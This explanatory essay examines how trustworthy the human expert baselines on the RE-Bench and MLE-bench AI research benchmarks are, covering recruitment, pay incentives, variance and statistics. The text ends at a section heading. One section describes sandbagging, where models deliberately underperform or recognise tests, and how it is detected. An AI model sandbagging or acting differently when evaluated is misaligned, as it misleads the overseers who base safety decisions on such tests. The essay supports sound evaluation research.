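# How reliable are human expert baselines on AI research and engineering benchmarks?

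## RE-Bench, MLE-bench and the human scores they use

RE-Bench and MLE-bench, both released in late 2024, are benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) for AI systems that do machine-learning research and engineering. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, made RE-Bench, and OpenAI made MLE-bench. Each includes a human baseline, which is the set of human results that evaluators compare with an AI agent's results on the same tasks. METR collected its baseline by giving experts eight hours to work on a task. OpenAI took its baseline from the final rankings of past contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

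Evaluators usually use human expert baselines to measure how close AI systems have come to expert work. They might also want to use them to notice when a system scores lower than it should. Human scores are much better suited to measuring progress than to catching underperformance, partly because of how RE-Bench and MLE-bench work.

### AI agents and AI research

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment, such as by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model and a scaffold. The scaffold is the software around the model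 that lets it run code, use tools and work in steps.

Scaffolds differ a good deal. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tried three in *MLE-bench*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's benchmark. AIDE is built for Kaggle-style problems. It searches through a tree of candidate programs and keeps prompting the model to improve its score until time runs out. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose scaffolds that give the model a set of tools and let it decide what to do next and when to stop.

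Developers test agents on AI research because success there could speed up progress in other areas. In a December 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, METR researcher Neev Parikh argued that a model that is very good at AI research can probably help to improve itself, which could quickly raise its abilities in quite different areas. He therefore considered skill at AI research an early warning of other capabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives AI systems that speed up AI research as an example of how progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030.

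The results can also influence company policy. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological risk tests, Anthropic and OpenAI both regard a system that could automate a junior AI researcher's work as high risk. Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench as a measure for the risk frameworks in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out how they will manage more capable models. A company could take a low score as a sign that stronger precautions can wait, so the score needs to be accurate.

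### RE-Bench

RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research engineering tasks, which Kwa and colleagues list with their scoring functions. Several use "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better.

| Task | What the person or agent has to do | What METR measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that further trains a model run faster without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of the running time |
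| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast low-level code for a graphics processor (GPU) that computes running totals of a function | Logarithm of the running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with scrambled word representations | Logarithm of (loss − 1.5) |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best settings for a training run from experiments at least fifty times smaller | Loss with the chosen settings, plus the error in the predicted loss |
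| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without division, exponentiation and other standard operations | Logarithm of (loss − 1.5) |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a useful chatbot | Win rate against two other versions of the model, with a larger model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

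All seven tasks are open-ended, and a better solution earns a higher score. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Parikh said METR wanted people to make some progress early, so that even a weak attempt would yield information, and wanted nobody to reach the maximum score within eight hours. It also wanted tasks whose solutions were not widely available online. The ban on division, which looks contrived, serves that purpose by ruling out the standard methods, so the person or agent has to find substitutes.

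METR tried to hold conditions equal by having people and agents work in the same environment under the same rules and letting both check their current score as they went. Parikh said METR fixed time instead of money because it was simpler; matching dollars would have meant varying the costs of labour and computing separately. People could use the internet and AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that the AI tools may have biased the human scores upwards.

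Raw results on the seven tasks are in different units, so METR puts them on a common scale with two fixed points. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, the working but mediocre code that everyone receives. A score of 1 means a result as good as the reference solution, a strong solution prepared by the task's designer. If m is the measured result, m₀ the result of the starting solution and m₁ that of the reference solution, then

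score = (m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

METR measures the logarithm of a script's running time. If the script takes 100 minutes at the start and 50 minutes in the reference solution, an attempt that cuts the time to about 71 minutes scores 0.5, and one that cuts it to 25 minutes scores 2. Scores can therefore exceed 1, and Parikh said that some people beat the reference solution on certain tasks.

A score of 1 on this scale represents the task designer's solution, not the performance of the experts in the baseline. By Parikh's account, the designers were fairly expert in the area of their task and worked on their solutions for a few days or perhaps a week, while the baseline experts had eight hours. An agent that scores 0.6 has done worse than the designer but may still have matched or beaten the experts, depending on what they scored on that task. Kwa and colleagues set their pass mark for human-level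 performance on RE-Bench at the average score of people who had worked for between seven and nine hours. Equal gains on the scale are also not equally hard. The tasks contain easy early gains by design, and Parikh agreed that doubling a score is more than twice as impressive.

METR also uses RE-Bench in its measure of "time horizon". Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains this as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model's estimated chance of success is 50%. Each RE-Bench task counts as eight hours of work in this measure, which makes the human scores part of a widely quoted trend as well as a standard for judging individual agents.

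### MLE-bench

OpenAI took all 75 problems in MLE-bench from finished Kaggle competitions. Its engineers started with 5,673 competitions, dropped the less carefully vetted ones that Kaggle calls community competitions, and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. They looked for problems that were relevant to current machine-learning work, clearly described, and scored by rules they could run on their own computers. The chosen competitions covered topics such as the breakdown of mRNA vaccines, the text of ancient scrolls and the detection of whale calls, and their prizes totaled about $1.9 million.

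Chan and colleagues sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time spent training models. They labelled 22 competitions low complexity (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten hours). These times are the engineers' own estimates, assuming today's tools, rather than measurements of people at work. They also don't indicate how long a winning solution would take, since a sensible solution is far from a winning one.

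In MLE-bench's standard set-up, an agent has 24 hours per competition and a machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU. It receives the competition's description and data, trains a model, and submits a file of predictions. OpenAI forbids agents to write the predictions by hand or look up other people's solutions, and it runs software to detect copying from the best-known public ones. The agent can check that its file is valid, but the checker gives no score. By contrast, many Kaggle competitions let contestants submit up to five times a day and see how each attempt scored on a public leaderboard.

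After the run, OpenAI's grading code scores the file by the competition's own rule and finds where that score would have placed on the private leaderboard, Kaggle's final ranking, which uses test data that competitors could not score against during the contest. Chan and colleagues preferred this leaderboard because some contestants had tuned their entries too closely to the public one. Depending on its place, the agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal or no medal, under rules that vary with the number of teams. In most cases OpenAI had to make a new test set, so the agent and the contestants were not scored on exactly the same data.

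MLE-bench's main result is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. The best agent in the 2024 paper, OpenAI's o1-preview model with the AIDE scaffold, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts, a figure now of historical interest only. The measure is still demanding. Chan and colleagues could find only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, so a perfect score would match the career of an extraordinary contestant, not the ability of a typical professional. An agent that wins no medal in a given competition may still have beaten most of the human entrants.

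### Two kinds of human baseline

METR recruited a small group of people for the RE-Bench baseline and matched most of them to a task in their own specialty. They worked under timed test conditions with the same hardware as the agents. The MLE-bench baseline comes from a large, self-selected group of contestants. Some of its competitions drew more than a thousand teams, and the contestants often had weeks or months and could use their own hardware. Some competed as long ago as 2013, using the methods available then.

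The two baselines are therefore likely to go wrong in different ways. The main risk with a small sample is chance, since another handful of experts might have done noticeably better or worse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report the number and qualifications of participants because small samples give noisy estimates, and it notes that human baselines for machine-learning benchmarks have often had this problem. A Kaggle ranking of a thousand teams has little noise of this kind, but nobody controlled the conditions under which the teams worked. The ranking gives each team's score but not the hours or computing power the team used, and having more teams would not provide that information.

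RE-Bench offers a fairer comparison between humans and agents than MLE-bench, whose human contestants worked under different conditions from the agents. However, RE-Bench's human baseline comes from a small number of people, far fewer than MLE-bench's.

### Expert level and full effort

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models, when instructed to, did badly on selected kinds of question. Concern about sandbagging has grown as tests in general have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

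A low score can be called suspicious only relative to a stated comparison point, such as the average expert's score, a bronze medal or the agent's own earlier result. The shortfall is how far the agent scores below that point. A shortfall is anomalous when it is larger than would be expected from an agent of that ability making a full effort. Sandbagging can cause an anomalous shortfall, but so can a broken tool or a poor scaffold, without any intent to underperform.

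A human baseline shows how an agent compares with experts, but not whether the agent is performing as well as it can. These two questions are easy to confuse. Suppose that experts average 0.6 on a RE-Bench task. An agent that scores 0.3 may be at the limit of its ability, while another that scores 0.7 may be capable of 1.2.

To judge an agent's effort, an evaluator needs an estimate of that agent's own ceiling. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) requires either that elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability on a test, bring performance close to the system's ceiling, or that evaluators know how to extrapolate from the observed score to the ceiling. Experiments on sandbagging also compare a model with itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises one in which researchers recorded each model's normal score on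 a test of general knowledge, then prompted it to aim for a set accuracy and measured the difference from its normal score, without using a human score.

In MLE-bench, the same model's results varied widely with the scaffold, with no sign of sandbagging. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with three scaffolds, and it won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. OpenHands and MLAB, the two general-purpose scaffolds, tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although the instructions told the agent to keep improving for the full 24 hours. Comparing the 0.8% result with the Kaggle rankings would correctly show that the MLAB agent was far below a medal-winning contestant, but it took a run with another scaffold to show that the same model could win medals about ten times as often.

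In multiple-choice tests, a score well below what guessing would produce suggests that the test-taker knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrowed this idea from clinical neuropsychology, but when told to underperform, the small models in that study favoured certain answer positions instead. RE-Bench and MLE-bench have no guessing level to fall below, so an agent that achieves nothing scores 0, or wins no medal, whether it tried or not. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) treats separating sandbagging from genuine incompetence as a statistical problem, to be solved from a series of test scores.

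The makers of both benchmarks intended to compare AI agents with human experts. Chan and colleagues list comparability with human-level performance as one of their two main design choices. The full title of METR's paper on RE-Bench includes the phrase "against human experts", and Parikh said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that for AI research METR cares mostly about what models can do, and less about their tendencies. He also described an "elicitation gap" between how models performed and how they might perform if METR spent much longer eliciting their abilities, so METR did not present its agents' scores as the best they could achieve.

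To judge an agent's effort from a human baseline, an evaluator therefore needs a reason to expect that this agent, trying its hardest, would have reached a particular point on the human scale, and neither benchmark provides one.

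## How the human experts were selected and motivated

Human baselines for the same task can differ considerably depending on who attempts it and why. Evaluators recruit from the people they can reach, screen them, and assign tasks. Pay affects how hard people try and when they give up, and people who already know the tools don't have to spend time learning them. An agent that matches one group of experts might therefore fall well short of another.

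### METR's recruits

Neev Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that METR found some of its RE-Bench experts through its professional network and others in top PhD programmes. He thought the rest were applicants for machine-learning engineering jobs at METR, who attempted a RE-Bench task after passing earlier rounds of tests. He could not say how many had PhDs. He said many very strong engineers at leading AI companies never went to graduate school, and he considered a good number of METR's recruits world-leading experts.

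Job applicants presumably had more reason to do well than people working only for an hourly fee. This would be hard to check now because METR did not record the sessions. It asked people to score their own work as they went along and sometimes to write down their ideas, so it has logs but no full account of what they did.

METR matched people to tasks, so someone with a lot of experience in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) would get the fine-tuning task. Most people did only one task, though a few who were especially keen or skilled did more. The baseline therefore shows how specialists perform in their own specialty. An agent has to attempt all seven tasks, and its average score is compared with the combined average of several groups of specialists. A single engineer who attempted all seven would probably score lower than the specialists' average.

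METR's later documents describe a wider pool of recruits. Kwa and colleagues write that RE-Bench used the same pool as HCAST, a larger METR collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. METR's recruits had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that recruits who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks, so the five-year average may overstate the experience of the RE-Bench group.

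METR also advertised for people in *Contractor Software Engineers*, an undated job posting that offered $100 an hour plus bonuses. It said that applicants did not need formal credentials because METR would judge them on a sample task. Mercor's advertisement, *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks*, sought experienced engineers and researchers to attempt research tasks under the same limits on time and computing power as AI agents.

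METR's recruits were not necessarily the best people in the field. In a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the time-horizon paper, one of the paper's main authors described the recruits as skilled professionals but added that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster. On RE-Bench, where everyone has the same eight hours, faster engineers would presumably score higher. The main worry about automated AI research concerns the work that laboratory employees do, and an agent could match METR's average recruit and still be well behind them.

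Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR for drawing general conclusions about "humans" from a small group of people, most of whom it found through its employees' contacts. He cites METR's HCAST paper, in which 140 engineers made 563 attempts, or about four each. He estimates that the time-horizon paper ended up with about three successful attempts per HCAST task. The objection is strongest against claims about people in general. RE-Bench compares agents with experts, so its participants only need to represent machine-learning experts, but a group recruited from one organisation's contacts might not. METR's contacts might be better or worse than the average expert at this kind of work.

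### Familiarity with the work

An expert who knows a piece of software well can be many times faster than an equally able newcomer. Kwa and colleagues timed METR staff on five real problems from a code repository those staff maintained, then had outside contractors attempt the same problems. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and both produced work that METR could use unchanged. On a harder one, the maintainer took 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 minutes and submitted a solution that needed corrections.

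Five problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large. The AI agents' success rates also fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. METR now recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little background on the project could finish in two hours. Witkin uses the same data to argue, more harshly, that METR's times make AI systems look closer to replacing professionals than they are, because employers normally give work to people who already know it.

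The gap may be smaller on RE-Bench. Its tasks are self-contained, and no one's regular job involves tasks like building a language model without division. METR also matched people to tasks, so they had some of the background that the contractors lacked. Unfamiliarity still slows people down. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts at its tasks and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took much of the time. That overhead would matter much less over eight hours.

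### The 1.5-hour human time horizon

Pay caused a more surprising problem in METR's time-horizon work. Kwa and colleagues estimate a system's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

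For HCAST tasks, t is the average time taken by the people who succeeded, so the choice of recruits directly affects each model's time horizon. If METR had hired people who took twice as long on every task, the time horizons would have doubled without any change in the models. On RE-Bench, where t is always eight hours, better recruits would instead raise the score a model needs to succeed.

METR also calculated a time horizon for the recruits themselves. Because it paid them for up to eight hours on a task, Kwa and colleagues expected the result to be about eight hours, but it was about 90 minutes. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3 model had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. Taken literally, these figures would mean that o3 had already overtaken the skilled professionals whose work METR was using as its standard.

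Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low. METR was trying to collect times from successful attempts, and its payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early on a difficult task and move on to ones where they expected to earn more. Other people failed because they lacked the right expertise, or stopped for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or an interruption. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* repeats the explanation about pay.

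Witkin's description of the bonuses shows how this could happen. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who completed a task also received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people had spent on it. The fastest person received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. If the average time was four hours, someone earning $100 an hour would receive a $200 bonus for completing the task and another $400 for being the fastest.

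| What the person does | Total pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes in 3 hours, faster than everyone else | $900 | $300 |
| Finishes in 6 hours, but someone else is faster | $800 | $133 |
| Gives up after 1 hour | $100 | $100 |
| Works for 8 hours without finishing | $800 | $100 |

People earn more per hour on tasks they can finish than on hopeless ones, which pay only the basic rate. Someone with several other tasks to choose from therefore has an incentive to drop the hard ones quickly. That would produce many failures on long tasks, even if the person could have completed them with more patience.

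### Disagreement over METR's incentives

Witkin thinks the payment scheme distorted the results in the opposite direction. He argues that people had a reason to work slowly because they earned more in total the longer they worked. The speed bonus did little to offset this, since only one person per task could win it. The example above shows that he and METR could both be right. A person with no other task to move on to gains by carrying on slowly, because each additional hour earns another $100, while a person with plenty of other tasks does better by giving up. Neither side has data that separate the two effects. Paying two similar groups differently for the same tasks would test this directly.

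Counting only successful attempts also affects the times. METR kept times from 286 of about 460 HCAST attempts, after removing failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an outsider who wrote one of the tasks explains why this makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The contributor compares a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours with one that takes them 1 to 100 hours. If everyone stops at about eight hours, the successful attempts at both tasks will have similar times, even though the second task usually takes far longer.

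Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say it is greatest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. METR confirmed in a January 2026 note that treating a failed attempt as evidence of a longer task would have raised the estimates. Witkin's argument implies that the recorded times are too long, while omitting failures would make them too short. The two errors might partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large either one is.

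METR's researchers estimated the time for tasks where they had no successful attempt to measure, including the HCAST contributor's task. Their main evidence for that task was the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both were paid more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusted the tester but was uneasy about the arrangement. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. However, removing all the estimated tasks barely changed the overall trend.

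METR's defence relies largely on that trend. Kwa and colleagues reran their forecast many times, multiplying each task's length by a random factor based on how much the human times had varied. According to the January 2026 note, this had little effect. Witkin replies that the errors may be systematic. Properly matched specialists might be much faster on long tasks but only slightly faster on short ones, in which case using their times would make AI progress look slower. Adding random noise would not reveal such an error, although the January note argues that the very wide range of task lengths limits its effect.

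This defence is of little help to an evaluator judging a single agent's score, because an error that changes every human time by the same factor can leave the trend intact but would distort a comparison between one agent and "expert level". In a reply to the HCAST contributor, a METR author likewise said that the team was more confident in an exponential trend than in the exact time horizons. Another said that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on human attempts, which helps explain why there were so few per task.

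*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that METR measured how reliably people completed each task but usually reports AI results at a fixed success rate, whatever the human rate was. If only 40% of people complete a long task, requiring a model to succeed half the time holds it to a higher standard. METR would answer that many of the people who failed could have succeeded but had no reason to continue. However, Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 model and classed 16 as premature abandonment too. They count such failures against the model but exclude the human ones from the task times. That is reasonable if pay explains most of the human failures, but much less so if the recruits often couldn't do the work.

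RE-Bench is less exposed to this problem, although Kwa and colleagues say that its recruits had mostly the same incentives as those on HCAST. METR told people to get the highest score they could in eight hours, so nobody could earn a bonus by reaching a target early and stopping. Most people also had only one RE-Bench task, so they had less reason to abandon it for another. When setting their pass mark, Kwa and colleagues left out anyone who worked for less than seven hours, which removes most people who quit early. The figure of 1.5 hours is therefore poor evidence that RE-Bench's human scores are too low, but it does show that skilled people can perform far below their ability when the evaluator rewards something other than a good result.

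### The Kaggle field

MLE-bench's human baseline comes from people who had entered Kaggle competitions by choice, often in teams, so OpenAI did not have to recruit or pay anyone. Contestants ranged from people trying out a new skill to professionals. Prizes averaged roughly $25,000 per competition, but only the leading teams could win money, so most contestants competed for medals, public rank, practice or enjoyment.

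Such contests reward teams for where they finish, whereas METR paid people for their hours regardless of how well they did. A team close to a prize has good reason to work until the deadline, while one far behind loses very little by quitting. High places in a Kaggle ranking therefore probably reflect both skill and sustained effort. Low places are harder to interpret, since a team might have struggled for months or made only one quick submission.

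Contestants also choose their own problems, and people are more likely to enter a competition on a subject they know. The effect is similar to METR's matching of experts to tasks, though nobody checks that the match is good. Teams make the comparison less even, because a ranked entry may combine the work of several people with different strengths, whereas each METR recruit worked alone.

Casual entries can make a rank look more impressive even when the best teams' scores stay the same. If 400 of the 1,000 teams in a competition submit once, do badly and leave, a team in 100th place is in the top 10% of the full ranking but only in the top 17% of the 600 teams that kept working. This matters for MLE-bench because Kaggle's medal rules depend partly on the number of teams.

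The number of teams in MLE-bench's competitions that gave up early or submitted only once is unknown, as is the proportion of professionals. Without those figures, an evaluator can't say that a score in the middle of the leaderboard represents the ability of a typical machine-learning engineer. The same agent could beat half the teams in a competition full of beginners but far fewer in a competition among specialists.

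### Standards for reporting a human baseline

Problems with human baselines are also common outside these two benchmarks. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. They then used a checklist of these recommendations to review 115 baselines from tests of general-purpose AI models. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between human and AI performance robustly, even though developers often describe their models as "super-human".

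The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, citing Wei's work, warns that careless recruitment can produce a biased group, and that evaluators sometimes give people a shortened version of a test to save money, which makes the human and AI results harder to compare. It also warns that some developers report that a model scored above the human average without saying how expert those humans were. *STREAM* recommends that evaluators calculate in advance how many people they need, based on the size of the difference they want to detect.

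*STREAM*, two of whose authors worked at METR, covers tests of chemical and biological risk but says that many of its principles also apply to tests of AI self-improvement. It asks developers to report the number and qualifications of participants, how they were recruited, how they scored, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. This applies even if someone else collected the baseline. Companies do not yet fully meet the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI model reports from spring 2025 with *STREAM* and found noticeable differences.

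The table applies to RE-Bench and MLE-bench the requirements for human baselines from *STREAM*, which are simpler to use here than the checklist by Wei and colleagues. For RE-Bench, "not known" means that neither Parikh's interview nor METR's later work settles the point, though the original RE-Bench paper may.

| Information required | RE-Bench | MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Not known | More than a thousand teams in some competitions; total number of people not known |
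| Qualifications | Experience in machine learning; exact mix not known | Not known |
| Recruitment | METR's contacts, top PhD programmes and METR job applicants | Contestants entered by choice |
| Likely sampling bias | Many recruits had a connection to METR | People chose their own competitions, and some entered casually |
| Human results | Average scores, with statistical error ranges for results that combine several people | A full ranking for each competition; error ranges not known |
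| Differences from the AI test | People mostly attempted one task in their specialty, while agents attempted all seven | People had different hardware, more time and, in most cases, different test data |
| How evaluators or organisers encouraged effort | Hourly pay and an instruction to maximise the score; size of any bonus not known | Prizes, medals and public rank; effort by individual teams not known |

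*STREAM* assesses how well developers report a test, so a baseline could meet every requirement and still be poor. For instance, a complete description of RE-Bench's recruitment would let readers judge which experts the agent had matched, but it would not make METR's contacts representative of all experts.

The requirement to describe how evaluators encouraged human effort is especially relevant to sandbagging. Evaluators worry that an agent might hold back, but people can too, and METR's experience shows that a payment scheme can unintentionally cause this. If a human baseline is too low for this reason, an agent that is holding back could still match it.

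## How widely experts differ and how many attempts are needed

Even well-chosen experts who all try hard will get different scores on the same task. The more their scores vary, the more attempts an evaluator needs to determine how an agent compares with them. For its RE-Bench baseline, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts, who scored 0.64 on average (*DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, 2025). The baseline covers seven tasks, so each has about ten attempts.

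### How far apart experts are

METR's clearest figures on the spread between experts come from tasks that people work on until they succeed, where the result is a time. In a March 2026 analysis of its time-horizon method, METR looked at tasks that several people had completed and modelled each person's time as

observed time = true length × e^ε

where ε is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.78. Under this model, about 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. If a task truly takes two hours, roughly one person in ten will finish in under 40 minutes and another one in ten will need more than six hours.

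METR's researchers estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions, and about 80% of these estimates fell within a factor of four. One person's recorded time is therefore only slightly more informative than such an estimate. When ε is averaged over several people, its standard deviation shrinks with the square root of their number. The 80% range narrows to a factor of about 1.65 with four successful attempts and about 1.4 with ten. The model covers only people who succeeded, so experts as a whole probably differ more.

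On RE-Bench the time is fixed and the score varies, so these factors don't carry over directly. Parikh did describe differences between groups of recruits to The Cognitive Revolution. The best performers generally came from METR's professional contacts, including people with experience at leading AI companies. Recruits from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, tended to do slightly worse. (METR's DeepSeek report does not list Upwork among its sources of recruits.)

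An agent's percentile among experts depends on the mix of recruits. For example, an agent that outscores 10% of METR's contacts and 40% of the other recruits would be at the 25th percentile if contacts made up half the group, but at about the 18th if they made up three quarters. Parikh expected this kind of drop if METR could recruit the strongest people in the field, and he thought the best human performance might be substantially better than anything METR had recorded.

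### What ten attempts can show

Suppose an agent scores below all ten experts on a task. It's tempting to conclude that almost any expert would beat it, but ten people are too few to show that. Let q be the share of all such experts who would score below the agent. If METR draws n experts at random, the chance that every one of them beats the agent is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest value of q that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

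q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten experts, q is 0.259. At one-sided 95% confidence, an agent that came last could still be as high as the 26th percentile.

| Experts who attempted the task | Highest plausible percentile of an agent that scores below all of them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45th |
| 10 | 26th |
| 30 | 10th |
| 59 | 5th |
| 299 | 1st |

An agent that scores below all five experts in a baseline might still be almost as good as the median expert. A result nearer the middle is even less precise. An agent that beats two of ten experts could plausibly be anywhere from the 3rd to the 56th percentile (two-sided 95% range).

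These limits apply to one task chosen in advance. An evaluator who scans all seven RE-Bench tasks for a poor result is much more likely to find one by chance. An agent as good as the experts, with scores that follow the same distribution, has a 1 in 11 chance of finishing behind ten experts on any one task. Over seven independent tasks, its chance of coming last at least once is 1 − (10/11)⁷, or about 49%.

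Picking out the largest shortfall adds a further error, because it tends to select tasks where the human average was high by chance. METR describes a similar problem with its timed tasks. Those with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, since extreme values in noisy data are usually partly due to chance. Using one method, METR estimated that correcting for noisy task lengths could lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

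METR placed DeepSeek-V3 at the 24th percentile of human experts on RE-Bench. Treating all 71 human attempts as independent draws from one population gives a 95% range from about the 15th percentile to the 35th. The true range is probably wider, because METR used only six of the seven tasks in that test and different people attempted different tasks.

Kaggle rankings have far less of this uncertainty. An agent that scored below all 1,000 teams in an MLE-bench competition would be no higher than the 0.3rd percentile of teams like those that entered.

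### Skill, luck and fit

The spread between experts has several causes, which a simple model can separate:

score = task average + skill + fit + luck

Skill is how much better or worse a person is than other experts across tasks. Fit is the extra advantage or disadvantage the person has on this particular task, perhaps from having done similar work before. Luck is whatever would change if the same person could start again with no memory of the first try, such as which idea they happened to test early.

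METR's 61 experts made 71 attempts in total, so at least 51 of them made only one. If someone with a single attempt scored 0.2, nobody can say whether they were a weak engineer, a strong one with the wrong background, or a strong one having a bad day. Adding a hundred more people with one attempt each would measure the total spread more precisely but would not show how much of it came from skill, fit or luck.

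The split between skill and luck matters because evaluators usually run an agent several times. METR ran DeepSeek-V3 five times on each task, which averages out much of the agent's luck but none of the experts'. Suppose that single human attempts average 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that skill and luck contribute equally to the variance. If the scores follow a bell curve, an agent that averages 0.24 over many runs is at about the 16th percentile of single human attempts. If each expert could also make many fresh attempts, their averages would be closer together, and the agent would be at about the 8th percentile. If nearly all the spread came from skill, the two percentiles would be almost the same.

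Unlike an agent, a person who repeats a task remembers what they learned the first time, so repeat attempts would not cleanly measure the effect of luck. METR could instead give each person several tasks to see whether the same people do well across tasks. A good result on one task could still come from either luck or a good fit between the person and the task.

Luck can strongly affect scores on the Scaling Law Experiment. METR found that models often did well by guessing lucky training settings, and it left the task out of its DeepSeek-V3 test because taking the best of several runs, as its method did, rewards lucky guesses. Nothing suggests that human scores on this task are immune to luck, and with about ten attempts, one or two lucky people could noticeably raise the average.

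Matching people to tasks reduces the variation due to poor fit, but it makes the tasks harder to compare. Parikh said that people struggled to write fast GPU code, a task on which OpenAI's o1-preview achieved the highest score of any person or agent. The task may be unusually hard for people, or METR's GPU specialists may have been weaker than its other recruits. Parikh mentioned that METR might not be able to reach talented GPU engineers at companies such as Nvidia. Because different people attempted different tasks, we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

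Software does the scoring in RE-Bench, which mostly avoids one possible source of noise, disagreement between graders. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade solutions to real software problems, the scores given by different contractors had a correlation of 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for engineers who maintained the code. A baseline that relied on contractors' grades would include this disagreement in addition to the differences between experts.

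### Combining results from several tasks

Averaging across tasks can make up for few attempts at each one. If single attempts have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of ten attempts has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.25. For 70 attempts spread evenly over seven tasks, the margin falls to about ±0.09. Similarly, an agent that scored below all ten experts on each of the seven tasks could be no higher than about the 4th percentile, assuming its true percentile is the same on each task.

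Both calculations require the errors on different tasks to be independent. If the errors on k tasks have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them is worth only as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. With seven tasks and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.75 tasks. The human averages on RE-Bench have several reasons to err together. METR drew its recruits for every task from the same sources, offered them similar incentives and let all of them use AI tools. If its contacts are stronger than typical experts, the human average will be too high on all seven tasks, and adding tasks will not bring it down.

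An agent's scores on different tasks also tend to be correlated. A scaffold that mishandles long outputs could lower an agent's scores on every task, so seven low scores might all have one cause. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. An unusually hard selection of tasks would therefore lower every model's result. METR partly accounts for these correlations by grouping similar tasks into families, giving each task in a large family less weight, and drawing whole families at random when it calculates error ranges.

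RE-Bench has so few tasks that an agent's performance on a handful of them can change the overall result. METR's current time-horizon suite contains about 230 tasks, of which only five are from RE-Bench. In March 2026, METR recalculated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without the tasks whose details are public, including all five from RE-Bench. The estimate fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the RE-Bench tasks were removed. Opus 4.6 had succeeded every time at turning GPT-2 into a chatbot, a task on which the previous version, Opus 4.5, had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR took the result as an illustration of how noisy small sets of tasks can be.

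### Mean, median and best

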